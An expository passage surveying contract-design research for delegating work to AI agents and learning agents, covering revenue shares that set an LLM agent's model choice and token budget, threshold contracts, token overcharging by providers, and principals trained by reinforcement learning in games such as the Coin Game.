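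A principal may also have to make offers before she knows who else will be available. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2026) study agents who arrive in a known order, each with a known probability of being available. The principal must offer each one a share as soon as that agent arrives. After the last offer, all the agents decide whether to work.

Later hires may reduce what an earlier one contributes, so Dütting and colleagues offer each agent twice the share he would need if hiring stopped with him. In the example with overlapping agents, the first would get 0.4 instead of 0.2, so he would still work if the second joined and cut his contribution from 0.4 to 0.2, but he would idle if it fell further. The policy allows some idling because an agent idles only if the others have made more than half of his contribution unnecessary. With submodular rewards,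 it earns the principal a constant fraction of what she could earn if she knew in advance who would be available. No policy can guarantee this if each agent must be sure on arrival that working will be in his interest, or if the rewards are XOS.

### When the same shares can lead to different outcomes

A single agent's best response is unique apart from ties, but a team can settle into different patterns under the same contract. In the example where two agents together succeed with probability 0.9, shares of about 0.13 and 0.12 are enough if each expects the other to work. If the second idles, the first gains only 0.13 × 0.4 ≈ 0.05 from working, less than his cost of 0.08, so he idles too. The second likewise idles if the first does. Both working and both idling are therefore Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only his own choice, and the principal earns nothing if both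 idle. She can rule out the idle equilibrium by offering the first agent slightly more than 0.2, so that he works whatever the other does, but this lowers her payoff from 0.67 to about 0.61.

The results on teams above assume that the agents settle into the equilibrium the principal prefers, but agents who learn by trial and error may not. If they all use no-regret algorithms, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, where no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This set is much broader than the set of Nash equilibria.

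Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) show in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* that, for submodular and XOS rewards, the best coarse correlated equilibrium earns the principal at most a constant factor more than the best Nash equilibrium without randomisation. For submodular rewards, which have diminishing returns, they also show how to adjust the shares so that every coarse correlated equilibrium earns her a constant fraction of the best possible. She is therefore guaranteed that fraction in the long run from a team of no-regret learners if she keeps these shares fixed. For XOS rewards, no contract can guarantee this in general, even if the agents always reach a Nash equilibrium.

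## A share of accuracy for a language model agent

Sreenivas and Larson study a language model agent that can choose one of several models and any number of tokens, so it has a continuous range of actions. A short formula still gives the best revenue share for this agent, and they test the formula on real models.

### What payment per token rewards

Providers mostly charge by the token or by subscription, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *Teaming Up with AI*. If the client pays p per token and each token costs the agent c to produce, the agent earns (p − c)x from x tokens, however good the answer is. When p is above c, every extra token is profitable, even one that adds nothing to the answer. If the client cannot tell which model wrote the text, the agent can also raise its profit by secretly running a cheaper one.

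*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a provider that can answer a set of questions with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. It charges 25% more than its cost, so it earns about 6 cents at 70% accuracy and 25 cents at 90%. The client values each percentage point at 2 cents, so the extra 20 points are worth 40 cents to her but cost 75 cents to produce. The provider still chooses 90%, because either option is a better deal for her than its only rival. In experiments with open models, choices like this made the market up to 19% inefficient.

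A provider can also charge for more tokens than the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could report four, and the client would see the same word. Charging by the character removes this incentive, but the provider still earns more from a longer text than from a shorter one.

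Subscriptions have the opposite fault, since the provider keeps the fee however little it computes. As preliminary evidence that providers respond to their own costs, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a drop in the performance of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort at a middle level. These changes also made answers faster, so saving money may not have been the motive.

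### The best share for one model

Under a revenue share, tokens are a cost to the agent and only accuracy brings it income. Sreenivas and Larson assume that a model given x tokens answers a percentage

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

of the questions correctly. M is the model's ceiling, the accuracy it approaches with unlimited tokens, and k measures how fast it gets there. Each token closes roughly a fraction k of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so later tokens add less than earlier ones.

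Let the unit of money be what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the client, who is the principal. The agent's payoff is then αq(x) − cx, where c is its cost per token. An extra token raises accuracy by Mke^(−kx), so the agent keeps adding tokens until its share of this gain, αMke^(−kx), has fallen to c. The first token gains the most, Mk. If αMk is no more than c, the agent does no work at all. The share at which it starts is the activation threshold,

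τ = c/(Mk).

Above this threshold, solving for x gives the agent's best token budget,

x* = (1/k) ln(α/τ),

and putting this budget into the accuracy formula gives M(1 − τ/α). The principal therefore earns

(1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

Raising the share α leaves the principal a smaller fraction, 1 − α, but reduces τ/α, the fraction of the ceiling that the agent leaves unreached. The two effects balance when τ/α² = 1, so her best share is √τ, which earns her M(1 − √τ)².

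Suppose M = 80 and τ = 0.04, which could come from k = 0.005 and c = 0.016. The principal does best by giving the agent a share of 0.2. The agent then uses 200 × ln 5 ≈ 322 tokens per question and reaches an accuracy of 64. The principal keeps 0.8 × 64 = 51.2. The agent receives 12.8, spends 5.15 on tokens and keeps 7.65.

If the agent kept the whole reward, it would spend twice as many tokens and reach an accuracy of 76.8. Welfare would be 66.5, compared with 58.85 at a share of 0.2. The difference, 7.65, equals what the agent keeps at that share. Sreenivas and Larson prove that this welfare difference always equals what the agent keeps at a share of √τ, but only for this form of accuracy curve.

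At first, the principal is assumed to check the answers for free. A fixed checking cost would not change her best share, because it is the same at every share. But if checking cost more than 51.2 in this example, she would do better not to hire the agent.

### Curves in place of lines

For any fixed token budget x, the agent's payoff αq(x) − cx is a straight line in α with slope q(x), just as for the actions in the earlier graphs. Each model offers one such line for every possible budget. The upper envelope of all these lines is a smooth curve,

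U(α) = M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)] for α above τ,

which bends upwards. Its slope at any share is the accuracy the agent delivers there. With two models there are two curves, and the agent follows whichever is higher.

Suppose a stronger model joins the one above. It has a ceiling of 100, an activation threshold of 0.0625 and the same k, so it costs about twice as much per token. These numbers are again illustrative.

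| share α | agent's payoff, cheaper model | agent's payoff, stronger model | agent uses | accuracy | principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | cheaper | 48 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 6.5 | cheaper | 64 | 51.2 |
| 0.25 | 10.9 | 10.1 | cheaper | 67.2 | 50.4 |
| 0.339 | 17.1 | 17.1 | stronger | 81.6 | 53.9 |
| 0.5 | 28.7 | 30.8 | stronger | 87.5 | 43.8 |

The agent switches at a share of about 0.339, which Sreenivas and Larson call θ. At that share, it cuts its budget from 427 tokens to 338, but each token costs more, so its spending rises from 6.8 to 10.6. Accuracy rises by 11 points, and the agent's share of that gain just covers the extra spending.

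With only the stronger model available, the principal would offer √0.0625 = 0.25 and earn 56.25. But at 0.25 the agent still prefers the cheaper model, so she has to raise the share to 0.339 to get the stronger one. She therefore has two candidates to compare:

- for the cheaper model, its own best share, √τ = 0.2, which earns her 51.2;
- for the stronger model, its own best share or θ, whichever is higher, here 0.339, which earns her 53.9.

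If the cheaper model's best share were above θ, she could ignore that model, because at θ the stronger one gives her higher accuracy for the same share. Her graph has a smooth hill for each model instead of the straight teeth of the earlier saw-tooth, but it still jumps where the agent switches models.

If the stronger model also has the lower activation threshold, the agent never uses the weaker one. A model can also go unused when no other model is better on both ceiling and threshold, like the middle action that no share could induce. For example, a third model with a ceiling of 85 and a threshold of 0.06 would have a higher ceiling than the cheaper model and a lower threshold than the stronger one. But it would earn the agent only 14.9 at a share of 0.339, and it is not the agent's best choice at any other share either.

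### Tokens before the first correct answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so a small budget buys nothing. Sreenivas and Larson add a number of burn-in tokens, b, during which accuracy stays at zero. The agent's best budget simply grows by b, because these tokens are a fixed cost that does not affect the value of later ones. But the agent must recover that cost, so it needs a higher share before it will work at all. The new threshold is τ multiplied by the number z above 1 that solves

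z − 1 − ln z = kb.

In the one-model example, a burn-in of 100 tokens gives kb = 0.5 and z ≈ 2.36, so the agent starts working at a share of 0.094 instead of 0.04. At that share, accuracy jumps from 0 to about 46. The principal's best share is still 0.2, but the burn-in lowers the agent's payoff there from 7.65 to 6.05. With a burn-in of 600 tokens, the agent would lose money at 0.2, and the principal would have to offer at least 0.23.

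If two models have the same k and b, burn-in also delays the switch to the stronger one, because its burn-in tokens cost more.

### Fitting the curves to real models

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve, including burn-in, to six small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They used 2,962 mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. In the table, M is a percentage and b is a number of tokens.

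| Model | MATH: M | k | b | MMLU-Pro: M | k | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50 | 0.00529 | 134 | 22 | 0.00366 | 162 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 0.00473 | 177 | 40 | 0.00474 | 164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 75 | 0.00081 | 982 | 24 | 0.00212 | 479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 92 | 0.00073 | 1,009 | 41 | 0.00141 | 440 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 84 | 0.00159 | 430 | 59 | 0.00202 | 422 |
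| Gemma 4 E4B | 85 | 0.00190 | 382 | 68 | 0.00235 | 413 |

The DeepSeek models, which are trained to reason at length, need about 1,000 tokens on MATH before they get anything right, and then improve slowly. The fits explain between 98.3% and 99.9% of the variation in accuracy.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks. Each model answered every question once under a generous limit, and the researchers counted an answer as correct at budget x if it was right and took at most x tokens. A curve built this way can only rise and must level off. It measures what happens when the agent cuts a model off, not whether a model answers better when made to think longer. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) tests the effect of longer thinking by fixing the number of reasoning tokens a model produces before it answers. It finds support for nearly the same curve in two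 reasoning models on five benchmarks, with an added constant for the accuracy a model has without any reasoning.

### What the agent learned

Sreenivas and Larson tested whether an agent would find its best response without knowing these values by training an agent on each pairing of a cheaper and a stronger model. In each of 2,000 rounds, the agent received a random share, chose one of the two models and one of 21 token budgets, and answered 16 questions. It used a bandit algorithm that estimates how the payoff from each choice depends on the share. Sreenivas and Larson set the cheaper model's cost at 0.005 per token and set the stronger model's cost separately for each pairing, usually to give the agent a reason to switch models. The thresholds below are therefore useful for testing the theory, but not for judging which model is better value at market prices.

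| Pairing | MATH: predicted θ | learned | MMLU-Pro: predicted θ | learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, DeepSeek 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma E2B, Gemma E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |
| Llama 1B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 1.331 | never switches | 6.931 | never switches |
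| DeepSeek 1.5B, Gemma E4B | always Gemma | always Gemma | 0.410 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, Gemma E2B | – | – | 0.280 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, Llama 3B | – | – | always Llama | always Llama |

In the four cases where the theory predicts no switch, the agent learned not to switch. In the other ten, the learned threshold was within 16% of the predicted one. Sreenivas and Larson attribute the differences to the coarse set of budgets and to noise in the models' answers.

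The agent's task was easier because the algorithm modelled payoffs as a combination of a constant, α and ln α, which are exactly the terms in the theoretical formula. A simpler algorithm without this help showed similar trends but needed 5,000 rounds. All runs used a single random seed. The agent also paid for its whole budget even when an answer was shorter, whereas an agent buying tokens from a provider would usually pay only for those it used.

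Sreenivas and Larson also replaced the bandit algorithm with large language models, which were told the costs, asked to maximise profit and shown a record of the last 20 rounds. All three (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B) chose the stronger model more often as the share rose. But Qwen and DeepSeek chose it too often at low shares, and all three set smaller token budgets than would have been best for them. The runs covered one pairing, lasted 220 rounds each, and left out the cost of running the language model that made the choices.

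### What the principal learned

The principal then used a standard bandit algorithm to choose among 21 shares over 3,000 rounds, an average of about 140 tries per share. Her final choice was close to the predicted share. The agent had already finished training on shares across the whole range from 0 to 1 and no longer changed its behaviour, so the experiment tests whether she can find the best share for a fixed response. It does not show what happens when both sides learn at once.

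Trying out different shares can be safer for the principal than trusting the formulas. For the two Llama models on MATH, the best share for inducing the smaller model is 0.137 according to the fitted values, and it would earn her about 37. A share of 0.367, just enough to induce the larger model, would earn her about 45. But the trained agent switches to the larger model only at 0.409. At 0.367 it would still use the smaller model, and she would earn about 30. At 0.41 she would earn about 42.

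### Paying above a threshold instead

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) study the same hidden choice of model in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, but arrive at threshold contracts, which pay a fixed amount for any score above a cut-off and nothing below it. Their client, unlike Sreenivas and Larson's, wants the most advanced model, for instance to summarise medical notes, and looks for the lowest payments that guarantee it. She knows from past data how often each model earns each score, but has only an upper limit on how much more the best model costs to run than the cheapest. Sreenivas and Larson instead assume that the agent uses publicly available models, so everyone knows the prices.

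The client uses the score as evidence of which model wrote the text. Saig and colleagues prove that her best contract has the form of a hypothesis test, a statistical rule for deciding between explanations of the data. It pays most for the scores that best distinguish the advanced model from the others. If higher scores are always relatively more likely under costlier models, the contract with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed amount for any score that reaches a cut-off. A share of the score would also pay for low scores, which cheaper models can easily get. Like the bonus of 3 for a reward of 7 in the running example, a contract based on a test can beat a revenue share but depends on the exact probabilities.

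If an answer can only pass or fail, and a failure is worth nothing, the two approaches lead to the same kind of contract, because a fixed payment for each pass is a share of what a pass is worth. The threshold formula gives the minimum payment, which is the extra cost of the best model divided by its extra chance of passing. Saig and colleagues computed payments for two sets of programming problems, using three models from the CodeLlama family. The easier set required the higher payment because the models' pass rates were closer together, so a pass was weaker evidence that the agent had used the best one. Not knowing the agent's costs raised the payment by about 15% on both sets.

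MT-Bench tests conversation and gives scores from 1 to 10. With these scores, the best contract depends on whether the client wants to minimise her average payment or her maximum payment. Among contracts that never pay less for a higher score, the one with the lowest average payment pays only for the top scores. It costs her $4.82 per million tokens on average, but she may have to pay up to $12.20. The contract with the lowest maximum payment pays nothing for the worst scores, a basic amount for most and extra for the best. It costs $5.48 on average and never more than $6.63.

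Scoring answers also costs money, and a client can save some of it by checking selectively. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the client sees a free but rough signal before deciding whether to pay for a proper evaluation. In one question-answering example, the agent chooses among three OpenAI models, and the signal is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. The best contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it. For a short answer, the client pays for a comparison with a reference answer and gives the agent $0.47 if its answer is better. Under this contract, the agent chooses the most expensive model and the client earns $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt.

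## Principal and agents trained together by reinforcement learning

In a Markov game, unlike in most of the settings so far, what an agent does in one round affects the job it faces in the next. At each step, every player observes the current state and chooses an action. The actions determine the players' rewards and the probability of each possible next state. Tłuczek and colleagues add a principal to such a game as an extra player, who in each state offers all the agents the same share α. As before, each agent can reject the offer or make a move at a fixed cost c. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and each player tries to maximise its total reward over the episode.

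### One line per policy

Suppose a single agent receives a fixed share α of the reward throughout the episode. If the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, brings in R(π) on average over the episode and costs the agent C(π), its payoff is αR(π) − C(π). *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that R(π) and C(π) depend only on the policy, not on the contract. The payoff from each policy is therefore a straight line in α, so the earlier results for actions also hold for policies. Reward, cost and welfare rise along the envelope, and the best share is at a corner.

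*Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) derives the same threshold formula for an agent that takes several actions in sequence, with whole strategies in place of single actions. Outside contract theory, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same picture for any decision-maker that adds up several objectives with fixed weights. In a linear contract, the objectives are reward and cost, and the share is the weight on reward.

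There are usually far too many lines to list. With five states, three actions and three steps, the agent has 3¹⁵ policies, or about 14 million. But finding its best policy at a given share α is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent receives α times the reward, minus its cost, at each step. The principal can therefore use the recursive search described earlier, which needs only the agent's best response at a few chosen shares.

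### When the share depends on the state

An example from Ivanov and colleagues shows what changes when the principal can offer different shares in different states. The agent does the same job twice. Each time, it can work at a cost of 0.8 and succeed with probability 0.9, or idle at no cost and succeed with probability 0.1. A success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) and a failure nothing, so any payment for success is a revenue share. The first result determines which of two states the agent is in the second time.

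Working raises the expected reward of a job from 0.16 to 1.4. If the principal offers a constant share of the reward, the agent works on both jobs once the share reaches 0.8/1.244 ≈ 0.643, and at that share the principal earns 1 in total.

If the second share can depend on the first result, the agent also considers what it will earn later. Let U₁ be its expected payoff from the second job after a success, and U₀ its expected payoff after a failure. Working on the first job raises the chance of success by 0.8, so the agent works if

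1.244α + 0.8(U₁ − U₀) ≥ 0.8, which means α ≥ 0.643 × (1 − U₁ + U₀).

The threshold for the first job now depends on shares that the principal will offer only later.

| First share | Second share after success | Second share after failure | Agent's choice on the first job | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 | works | 1.00 |
| 0.579 | 0.643 | 0 | works | 1.06 |
| 0.643 | 0.643 | 1 | idles | 0.11 |

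In the last row, the principal has only raised a share, but the agent now tries to fail because the second job pays better after a failure. Raising a constant share can never reduce the expected reward. With one share for each state, the agent's payoff from each policy is still linear in the shares, but its graph is a flat surface in many dimensions instead of a line. The principal has many numbers to choose, as she did with a separate payment for each outcome.

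In the second row, she earns more by threatening to offer nothing after a failure. (Ivanov and colleagues give her total as 1.04, which leaves out the chance that an idle agent succeeds.) But an agent that works still fails one time in ten, and after a failure she would earn 0.5 from the second job by offering 0.643 again, but only 0.16 by carrying out the threat. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal's offer in every state is the best one for her from then on. This rules out such threats and gives the first row. They argue that this equilibrium suits learning agents better, since an agent that is still exploring will make mistakes that a threat would punish.

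Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* that a principal who can commit to threats can earn strictly more than she would from shares or payments that depend only on the current state, if her payments also depend on how the agent reached that state. Finding even approximately optimal payments that depend only on the state is NP-hard. Letting payments depend on the history makes the problem easier, because the principal can summarise the whole history in one number, the payoff she has promised the agent from that point on. Bollini and colleagues use this to compute a nearly optimal plan in polynomial time.

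### When there are several agents

With several agents, the geometry can fail even if the share is constant. One agent's payoffs are still straight lines in the share as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed. But a new share may change the other agents' policies, and this changes the slope of every line.

Suppose a red coin is worth 1 if the red agent collects it and 0.2 if the blue agent does. Chasing it costs either agent 0.05, and if both chase it, each is equally likely to get there first. When the share α is between 0.05 and 0.5, only the red agent chases the coin, so the expected reward is 1. Above 0.5, the blue agent chases it too, because its expected pay of half of 0.2α is more than 0.05, and the expected reward falls to 0.6. The principal's profit can therefore drop at a threshold as the share rises, whereas with one agent it can only jump up there.

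### How Tłuczek and colleagues train the players

Tłuczek and colleagues use trial and error instead of geometry, and their agents differ in skill. Each agent has a hidden type θ, a number that multiplies every reward it collects, so an agent of type 0.5 brings in half as much from the same coin as an agent of type 1. The principal sees the rewards but not the types. She has to offer every agent the same share, so she cannot pay a less skilled agent at a higher rate.

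Every player starts with a random policy, and training repeats the following steps.

1. The players play a batch of episodes. At each step the principal draws a share from her normal distribution for the current state. The agents see the share and respond, and the program adds each player's income to its wealth so far.
2. The program averages each player's final wealth over the batch and estimates how small changes to that player's policy would change the average. This estimate is the policy gradient.
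3. Each player's policy moves a small distance in the direction that raises its own average. The size of the move is the learning rate.

The experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of this kind that limits how far a policy can move in one update.

### Why the principal has to learn slowly

At the start of training, the agents have not yet learned to reject bad offers. A principal who adapted faster than they did would find that they accept any offer, and would immediately cut their share to zero. The agents would then learn that taking part never pays, and nobody would earn anything. The free-fall contract described earlier exploits the same delay in an agent's learning, but it ends when the agent is about to give up.

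Tłuczek and colleagues therefore set the principal's learning rate far below the agents', so that the agents have largely adapted to her current policy before she changes it. This follows the mathematical theory of coupled learners that learn at two different speeds. Their experiments compare principals with different goals but do not compare different learning rates, so the evidence that the rates matter comes from other work.

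*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests many combinations of learning rates in a game without payments. A policy controls a simulated hopping robot, and a model of the environment adapts to the policy, much as agents adapt to a principal. The robot's score fell to about 3.3 when the policy learned at least as fast as the model, and was reliably high only when the model learned much faster. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a method for training language models on human preferences, also gives the responding player the larger learning rate.

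Another solution is for the principal to finish learning about the agent before she tries to steer it. Helou (2026) analyses this approach in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*. The principal holds her payments fixed for a batch of episodes, observes how often the agent takes a given action, and adjusts the payment until she finds the smallest one that induces that action in each state. She then chooses which actions to pay for. Helou proves that average welfare approaches the optimum, provided the agent has low regret and visits every state often enough. The principal must be able to observe the agent's actions, because she pays for them directly.

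The principal needs to learn slowly, but that is not enough. According to Tłuczek and colleagues, a principal who cares only about her own wealth may still settle on shares that barely cover the agents' costs, which leaves them little reason to explore or improve. The saw-tooth graph suggests a further problem. In the running example, a share just below 1/4 earns the principal nothing, so if she drew her shares from a normal distribution centred on 1/4, half of her offers would fail. If nearly all of her draws fell below the threshold, they would earn her nothing, and the policy gradient would not indicate that a higher share would help.

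### Penalties for unequal wealth

Tłuczek and colleagues try two changes to the principal's objective, each with a strength λ. One adds λS, where S is the sum of the rewards that the agents collect, so at each step she maximises (1 − α + λ)S. With λ = 12, the factor in front of S falls only from 13 to 12 as the share α rises from 0 to 1, so she cares almost only about how much the agents produce.

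The other change subtracts λ times the variance of wealth across all the players, including the principal. If the agents' moves are fixed, each player's wealth is a straight line in α. Agent i's line rises with slope xᵢ, the reward it collected in that step, and the principal's falls with slope S. The variance is therefore a parabola in α, with its lowest point at some share α_V. Her own income pulls the best share below this point, to

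α* = α_V − S/(2λA), where A = (S² + x₁² + … + xₙ²)/(n + 1),

and the program limits the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose two agents collect 3 and 5 at a cost of 1 each, and nobody had any wealth before. Then S is 8, A is about 32.7 and α_V is about 0.735.

| Principal's objective | Share | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only equal wealth | 0.735 | 1.20 | 2.67 | 2.12 |
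| λ = 1 | 0.612 | 0.84 | 2.06 | 3.10 |
| λ = 1/6 or less | 0 | −1 | −1 | 8 |

The last row cannot happen in practice, because the agents would reject the offer. The formula divides a reward that already exists and does not account for whether the agents would still have produced it. The formula also depends on the unit of account. If all rewards, costs and past wealth doubled, the gap between α* and α_V would halve, so a value of λ that works in one game is a poor guide to the right value in another.

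Paying everyone the same share also has a limit in this example. The gap between the two agents is 2α, so the principal can narrow it only by paying both of them less, which widens the gap between them and her. Over a whole episode, however, she can also narrow it by offering a higher share in states where the poorer agent is likely to collect the next reward.

If a principal cared only about equality, she could do no better than to offer so little that every agent refuses, because everyone's wealth would then be equal at zero. Tłuczek and colleagues prove this, and they keep her own income in the objective to avoid an outcome in which nothing is produced.

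### The Coin Game

The experiments use two games, each with two agents, and average the results over five training runs with different random seeds. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid that always contains one coin. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, multiplied by the agent's type.

The table compares several principals. The Gini index measures inequality, so a value of 1 − Gini close to 1 means nearly equal wealth. "No principal" means that the agents keep everything. Only welfare in that row is comparable with the other rows, because the other measures cover two players instead of three.

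| Coin Game | Welfare | 1 − Gini | Wealth of the poorest | Variance of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 44.6 | 0.952 | 18.0 | 116.7 |
| Greedy principal | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 | 4.7 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 | 17.9 |
| Output bonus, λ = 12 | 43.0 | 0.852 | 6.9 | 73.0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 | 13.7 |

The greedy principal's game collapsed, and its variance is the lowest in the table because there was almost no wealth to divide. Welfare under the output bonus was unstable, halving to 21.2 when λ was raised from 12 to 15.

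The variance penalty and the fixed share produced the same welfare. A share changes the total only by changing what agents do, so the learned share seems to have improved the division of the rewards without making the agents more productive. The poorest player ended with 14.7 under the learned share and 11.2 under the fixed one. The fixed share was already a good rule, however, because with two equally skilled agents, a share of 2/3 gives each of the three players the same income before costs.

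The near-perfect equality of 0.992 probably describes averages over many episodes. If the poorest of three players has 14.7 out of a total of 45.5, the variance of their wealth can be at most about 0.4, but the table reports 13.7. The players' wealth must have been much less equal in single episodes.

Tłuczek and colleagues conclude that simple linear contracts can induce cooperation and make the system fairer without reducing welfare. The Coin Game results support the claim about fairness better than the one about cooperation, since welfare was only 2% higher than with no principal. A common share also gives an agent little reason to leave the other's coins alone, because whatever the share, a coin of the wrong colour is worth a fifth as much to the agent as one of the right colour.

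### Gather-Trade-Build

In the second game, agents gather resources, which they sell to each other or use to build houses. More skilled agents earn more from each house they build. Neither the principal nor the other agents can see what an agent owns.

| Gather-Trade-Build | Welfare | 1 − Gini | Wealth of the poorest | Variance of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principal | 171.0 | 0.929 | 63.0 | 1,481.0 |
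| Greedy principal | 134.5 | 0.854 | 17.7 | 736.2 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 180.7 | 0.917 | 38.3 | 946.2 |
| Output bonus, λ = 10 | 189.9 | 0.864 | 31.5 | 1,380.5 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 306.4 | 0.913 | 75.5 | 2,161.5 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 152.3 | 0.922 | 33.1 | 515.6 |

The weakest variance penalty gave the highest welfare, 70% above the fixed share, but also the highest variance. If every player's wealth had grown by 70%, the variance would have risen even more, to about 2,700, so wealth was slightly less spread out relative to its size than under the fixed share. The poorest player had twice as much wealth, but the Gini figures were almost the same, so the gain was in production rather than equality.

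The stronger penalty, λ = 1, instead cut the variance by almost half compared with the fixed share, but it also lowered welfare by 16% and left the poorest player slightly worse off. No setting in this game clearly improved both equality and welfare. The conclusion that fairness does not reduce welfare therefore rests mainly on the Coin Game, unless one judges fairness by the wealth of the poorest player.

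The average of 306.4 is also uncertain. Tłuczek and colleagues report that results for this setting varied widely between runs late in training, so one or two very successful runs out of five could account for much of that average. They also tried several values of λ for each penalty but only one fixed share.

In both games, the principals learned shares far from the one-step optimum α*, as Tłuczek and colleagues expected. The formula for α* uses rewards that the principal sees only after making her offer, covers a single step and ignores the agents' reactions, while training maximises her objective over the whole episode. The distance from α* therefore does not show how well she learned. The best constant share would be a more useful benchmark, and trying a few dozen values would give a good estimate of it, since there is only one number to vary.

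### A payment for every outcome in every state

Ivanov and colleagues let the principal set a payment for each outcome in each state, instead of a single revenue share. To find the cheapest payments that induce an action, she solves the same linear program as in the one-shot problem, but subtracts from each action's cost what the agent expects to earn later if it takes that action.

To find these future earnings, Ivanov and colleagues hold the principal's payments fixed and solve for the agent's best policy, then hold the agent's responses fixed and solve for the principal's best payments, and repeat. In a game with T steps, this reaches the subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 repetitions. Each repetition settles the play one step further back, starting from the end.

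When the players do not know the game, neural networks estimate the long-run value of each action. In randomly generated games with 1,023 states and two actions, the principal trained this way earned about 2% less than the optimum, although she chose the right action to induce in only about 90% of the states. Most of her mistakes were probably in states that the agent rarely reached or where the choice mattered little.

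This design can also reward cooperation in a way that a common revenue share cannot. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A common share multiplies all these numbers by α, so defecting is still better whatever the other agent does. If the principal instead adds 1 to each agent's payoff when both cooperate, neither gains by defecting alone, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If she also promises 2 to an agent that cooperates alone, cooperating is always at least as good as defecting. She doesn't pay this second amount if both agents cooperate.

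Ivanov and colleagues apply the idea to a Coin Game on a 7 × 7 grid. The agents keep their own rewards, and an outside principal pays them extra to raise the sum of those rewards, or welfare, while paying as little as possible. During training, the agents reached the highest possible welfare, and her payments amounted to just over 30% of it. Ivanov and colleagues then froze her policy and trained new agents from scratch. The results were nearly the same, and the new agents followed her recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. Tłuczek and colleagues report no comparable test.

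A simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid each agent a constant fraction of the *other* agent's reward, produced much lower welfare. This result does not show that paying each agent a share of its own reward would do worse.

On a smaller 3 × 3 grid, the principal's payments at first failed, because the new agents found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than following her recommendations would have. Raising the payments by 10% of welfare solved the problem. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that an approximation in training had made her payments slightly too low.

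### An agent with the wrong model of the world

These designs assume that the agent knows, or has correctly learned, how its actions affect the future. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* drops this assumption. The principal knows the true probabilities of moving between states, but the agent plans with different ones. She again solves linear programs from the last step backwards. She calculates her expected payment with the true probabilities, but uses the agent's probabilities in the conditions that make it choose an action.

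Suppose a task costs the agent 1 and succeeds half of the time, and success brings in revenue of 4. An agent that knows this needs a revenue share of 1/2 to accept the task, and the principal earns 1 on average. An agent that believes it will succeed 80% of the time accepts a share of 0.3125, because it expects to receive 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. It actually receives 0.625 on average and loses 0.375 per task, while the principal earns 1.375. The agent's overconfidence makes the slope of its line for this task too steep, so its threshold for accepting is too low.

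Simulations with five states, three actions and three steps show a similar pattern for general payments. When the agent's model was wrong, the principal promised it more in total but paid it less than if its model had been correct. The agent expected to earn more than it did.

The principal can also learn which model the agent uses. In the experiments, she started with 300 candidate models and updated their probabilities over 200 episodes according to how well each explained the agent's choices. If the agent's true model was among the candidates and each episode had three steps, she consistently identified it. With one step per episode she sometimes did not, because the agent rarely or never reached some states. Even small errors in her estimate could noticeably change her payments and reduce her profit. Here she observes the agent's actions directly, and extending the method to hidden actions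 remains an open problem.
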